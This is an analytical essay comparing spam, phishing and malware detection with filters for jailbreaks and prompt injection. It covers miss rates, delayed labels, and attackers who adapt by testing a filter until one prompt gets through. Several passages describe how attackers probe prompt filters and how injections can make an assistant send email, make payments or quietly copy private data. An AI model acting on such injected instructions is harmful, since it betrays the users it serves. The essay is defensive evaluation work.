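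Real users also make mistakes in their reports. In *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, Cormack and Lynam checked the records of one person who had used a spam filter for eight months and reported the errors he noticed. Of his 40,048 spam messages, 421 were still recorded as good mail. That is about 1% of his spam, and the best filter in the public test missed only 1.8%, so an owner who relied on such records could leave out a large share of the misses. Any filter that correctly blocked those 421 messages would also be counted as raising false alarms, which Cormack and Lynam estimate would inflate the best filters' false-positive rates more than tenfold.

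The TREC messages were fixed in advance, so nobody could change the spam in response to a filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied senders who change their spam to get past a filter. A "good word" attack adds words typical of legitimate email to a spam message. Lowd and Meek compared passive attackers, who get no feedback from the filter, with active attackers, who can send it test messages.

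Against a simple type of filter called naive Bayes, passive attackers who added random or common words had no success, according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). The filter's formula explains why. Each word $w$ in a message adds

$$\ln\frac{\Pr[w \mid \text{spam}]}{\Pr[w \mid \text{good mail}]}$$

to the spam score. A word that is equally common in both kinds of mail adds zero, however often the sender repeats it. Only words that are much more common in good mail lower the score, and feedback helps a sender find them. The same filter can therefore be reliable against senders who guess and much weaker against those who can test. Retraining on disguised spam also has a cost. In another study that Virus Bulletin reviewed, the added words made the filter more suspicious of ordinary mail, so it blocked more of it.

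### What stands behind 99.9%

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* states that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, which implies a miss rate below 0.1%, far lower than in any of the tests above. Google repeated the figure for phishing and malware in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025).

In a security whitepaper, Google attributes its claimed 99.9% block rate to its machine learning models "in conjunction with our other protections", so the figure doesn't measure a learned classifier alone. According to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, Gmail also holds back fewer than 0.05% of messages for a slower check. An email can wait a few minutes for such a check, but chatbot users expect an answer within seconds.

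Somanchi (2015), in *The mail you want, not the spam you don't*, wrote that less than 0.1% of email in the average Gmail inbox is spam. That figure is a share of delivered mail, whereas a miss rate is a share of all incoming spam. ITPro quotes Google as saying that 50% to 70% of incoming messages are spam. If 600 of every 1,000 messages are spam and the filter passes all the good mail, an inbox with 0.1% spam means a miss rate of about 0.07%. The two figures are similar only because spam is so common. They could differ greatly for prompts, where attacks are probably rare.

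Google's numbers are also hard to reconcile. It says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. TechRadar reported that a new model blocked an additional 100 million a day when Google already claimed to block 99.9% of spam. If the old system had missed all of those, and they made up less than 0.1% of spam, Gmail would have been receiving over 100 billion spam messages a day. The two counts come from different times and may cover different things, so this doesn't disprove the 99.9% claim. But outsiders can't treat 0.1% as a measured miss rate without knowing how Google counts the spam it misses.

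### Phishing victims before detection

Phishing sites imitate a company's website to steal passwords or payment details. Browsers warn visitors about sites that a blocklist or classifier has identified, so the damage depends heavily on how long it takes to identify them. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured this delay with the help of a large financial company. Many fake pages loaded images or other files from the company's real servers, which let the researchers record visits to those pages from October 2018 to September 2019.

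Oest and colleagues found that phishing sites were detected, on average, almost nine hours after the first victim arrived, and that the last victim arrived about 12 hours after detection. Of the visitors whose accounts criminals later accessed or used for fraud, about 63% had visited before the site was detected. Warnings then took time to reach browsers. One hour after detection, attacks were still 72% as effective as before. That fell to 44% after two hours and 10% or less after seven.

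The 63% is the share of successful attacks that came before detection. It isn't a miss rate, because people who saw a warning and left aren't counted among the victims. The owner of a prompt filter could calculate the same share for a newly discovered jailbreak family by searching stored prompts.

The average delay also obscures the worst cases. The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of targeted victims, and some sites stayed online for up to nine months. A detection rate that counts every site equally could therefore be high even if most victims were unprotected. The data covered about 39% of the known phishing hosts that imitated this company. They exclude any site that nobody ever identified, so the measured delay is probably too short.

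Attackers usually visited their own phishing sites about an hour before the first victim did, apparently to test the sites. Those visits could let the imitated company find a site before it does any harm. The prompts that someone sends while developing a jailbreak can give a filter's owner a similar early warning if the filter flags some of them.

### How far performance fell in each field

Classifiers did worse on new or harder attacks in most of these tests, as they did with prompts. The next table compares these results with those for prompt filters and for the network intrusion systems in the 1999 DARPA evaluation.

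| Field | Easier test | Harder test | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, Drebin | Random split | Later two years | F1 | 0.91 to 0.58 |
| Malware files, EMBER2024 classifier | Ordinary later files | Files all products first missed | AUROC | 0.997 to 0.954 |
| Spam, best TREC 2006 filter | Immediate labels | Delayed labels | AUROC | 0.9995 to 0.998 |
| Network attacks, DARPA 1999 | Old attacks | New attacks | Miss rate | 28% to 81% |
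| Prompts, Fomin's 18 datasets | Random split | Datasets left out | AUROC | 0.996 to 0.912 |
| Prompts, *JailbreaksOverTime* | First weeks | Nine months later | Miss rate | 0.2% to 5.5% |

These changes can't be ranked. F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test, and a miss rate depends on the threshold. AUROC depends on neither, but the three AUROC results come from tests that were hard for different reasons: files chosen because other products had missed them, labels that came late, and prompts from unfamiliar sources. The table leaves out the phishing study because it measured time and victims rather than how well a filter separated new attacks from harmless pages.

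Drebin and the filter in *JailbreaksOverTime* are the most comparable pair, since neither was updated as attacks changed. Drebin's miss rate rose from at most 17% to an average of 52%, a much larger increase than the jailbreak filter's. The difference may partly reflect the tests, since most of the jailbreaks were repeated draws from 76 originals, while the malware test used thousands of separate apps over a longer period. Fomin's results suggest that more varied prompts would have produced a larger decline in the jailbreak filter's detection rate.

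### Where prompts differ from files and email

| | Spam | Phishing sites | Malware | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | Almost nothing per message | A website and a mailing, often from a ready-made kit | A new or altered program | A reworded prompt |
| Feedback to the attacker | Limited, unless the sender tests an account | Browser warnings and fewer visitors | Private tests on a copy of the product | Immediate for jailbreaks, often indirect for injections |
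| Must the disguised attack still work? | Yes, a person must understand it | Yes, it must deceive a person | Yes, the program must run | Yes, but models understand many disguises |
| Speed and reliability of labels | Quick but incomplete user reports | About nine hours on average for detected sites | Weeks to a year for product verdicts to settle | Slow, and often no label at all |
| Base rate of attacks | 50% to 70% of Gmail's incoming mail | Very low among page visits | About 10% of Android apps | Unknown, probably very low in ordinary chat |
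| Speed of updates | After every message in TREC | Hours to reach most browsers | Daily updates for many products | Minutes for a signature, often weeks for retraining |
| Harm from one miss | Usually a nuisance | Fraud against at least 7% of known visitors | Possible loss of a whole computer | Usually small, occasionally very large |

Several of these differences make estimates for prompt filters less trustworthy. Attackers can easily try new prompts and immediately see which are refused, so they learn quickly, and a miss rate measured on old prompts can become outdated as soon as someone starts attacking the filter. Some filters that did well on fixed attacks have failed adaptive tests. Missed attacks are also hard to label, because people report spam but not their own successful jailbreaks, and random checks of passed traffic find few attacks when attacks are rare.

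Attackers also lose less by disguising prompts than by disguising spam or malware. Spam must stay readable to sell anything and malware must still run to do damage, which limits how far attackers can change either one and gives filters stable features to learn. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks do make a model's answers worse, but the loss varies a lot between attacks. A model that is better at reading disguised text would probably let attackers change their prompts even more.

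Other differences favour the prompt filter's owner. A malware author can test a file on a private copy of an antivirus product without leaving a record with its maker. An attacker testing a hosted prompt filter has to send prompts to it, so the owner can study the failed attempts and suspend accounts. (This advantage disappears if attackers can download the same filter, as they can with PromptGuard 2.) The owner also has the model that the attack targets, so they can replay a suspicious prompt and see whether it works. This gives a better label than waiting for antivirus products to agree.

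The estimate a filter's owner needs depends on how much harm one miss can do. The average miss rate is a good guide for spam, because each miss does little damage and the total grows with the number of misses. But if a jailbreak reliably gets help with a biological weapon, one success that the attacker can repeat matters more than the average over thousands of copied prompts.

### Why spam filters stayed useful

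Spam provides the best evidence that a learned filter can stay useful against adaptive attackers. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam found that content-only filters could remove 98% of one person's spam while losing 0.1% of good mail. For TREC 2006, the organisers collected new mail from two people whose older mail they had used the year before. One was receiving about 50% more spam and the other three times as much. But Cormack found that the new mail was no harder to filter, that the best and median filters had improved, and that "spammers have not defeated content-based filters".

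Providers have also kept changing their defences. Ars Technica's *Gmail’s AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years* (2023) describes a Google model trained to recognise words despite typing errors, inserted characters and lookalike letters. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. Gmail evidently blocks many files it has not seen before, but this figure covers only blocked files and doesn't measure how many it missed.

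This record is good evidence that a filter can remain useful for decades if its owner retrains it and adds other checks. It is weaker evidence that a miss rate measured at one time will last, because the successful filters kept changing. Spam also differs from attacks on language models because spammers need volume. A filter that stops 98% of their messages removes most of their income, while someone who wants a single harmful answer loses little from 49 refusals if the fiftieth prompt works.

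The comparison with spam fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. The victim of an injection is usually the user, who may notice that an assistant has sent the wrong email or made an unwanted payment and report it. Such reports give the filter's owner the kind of labels that kept spam filters up to date, but users may not notice an injection that quietly copies private data.
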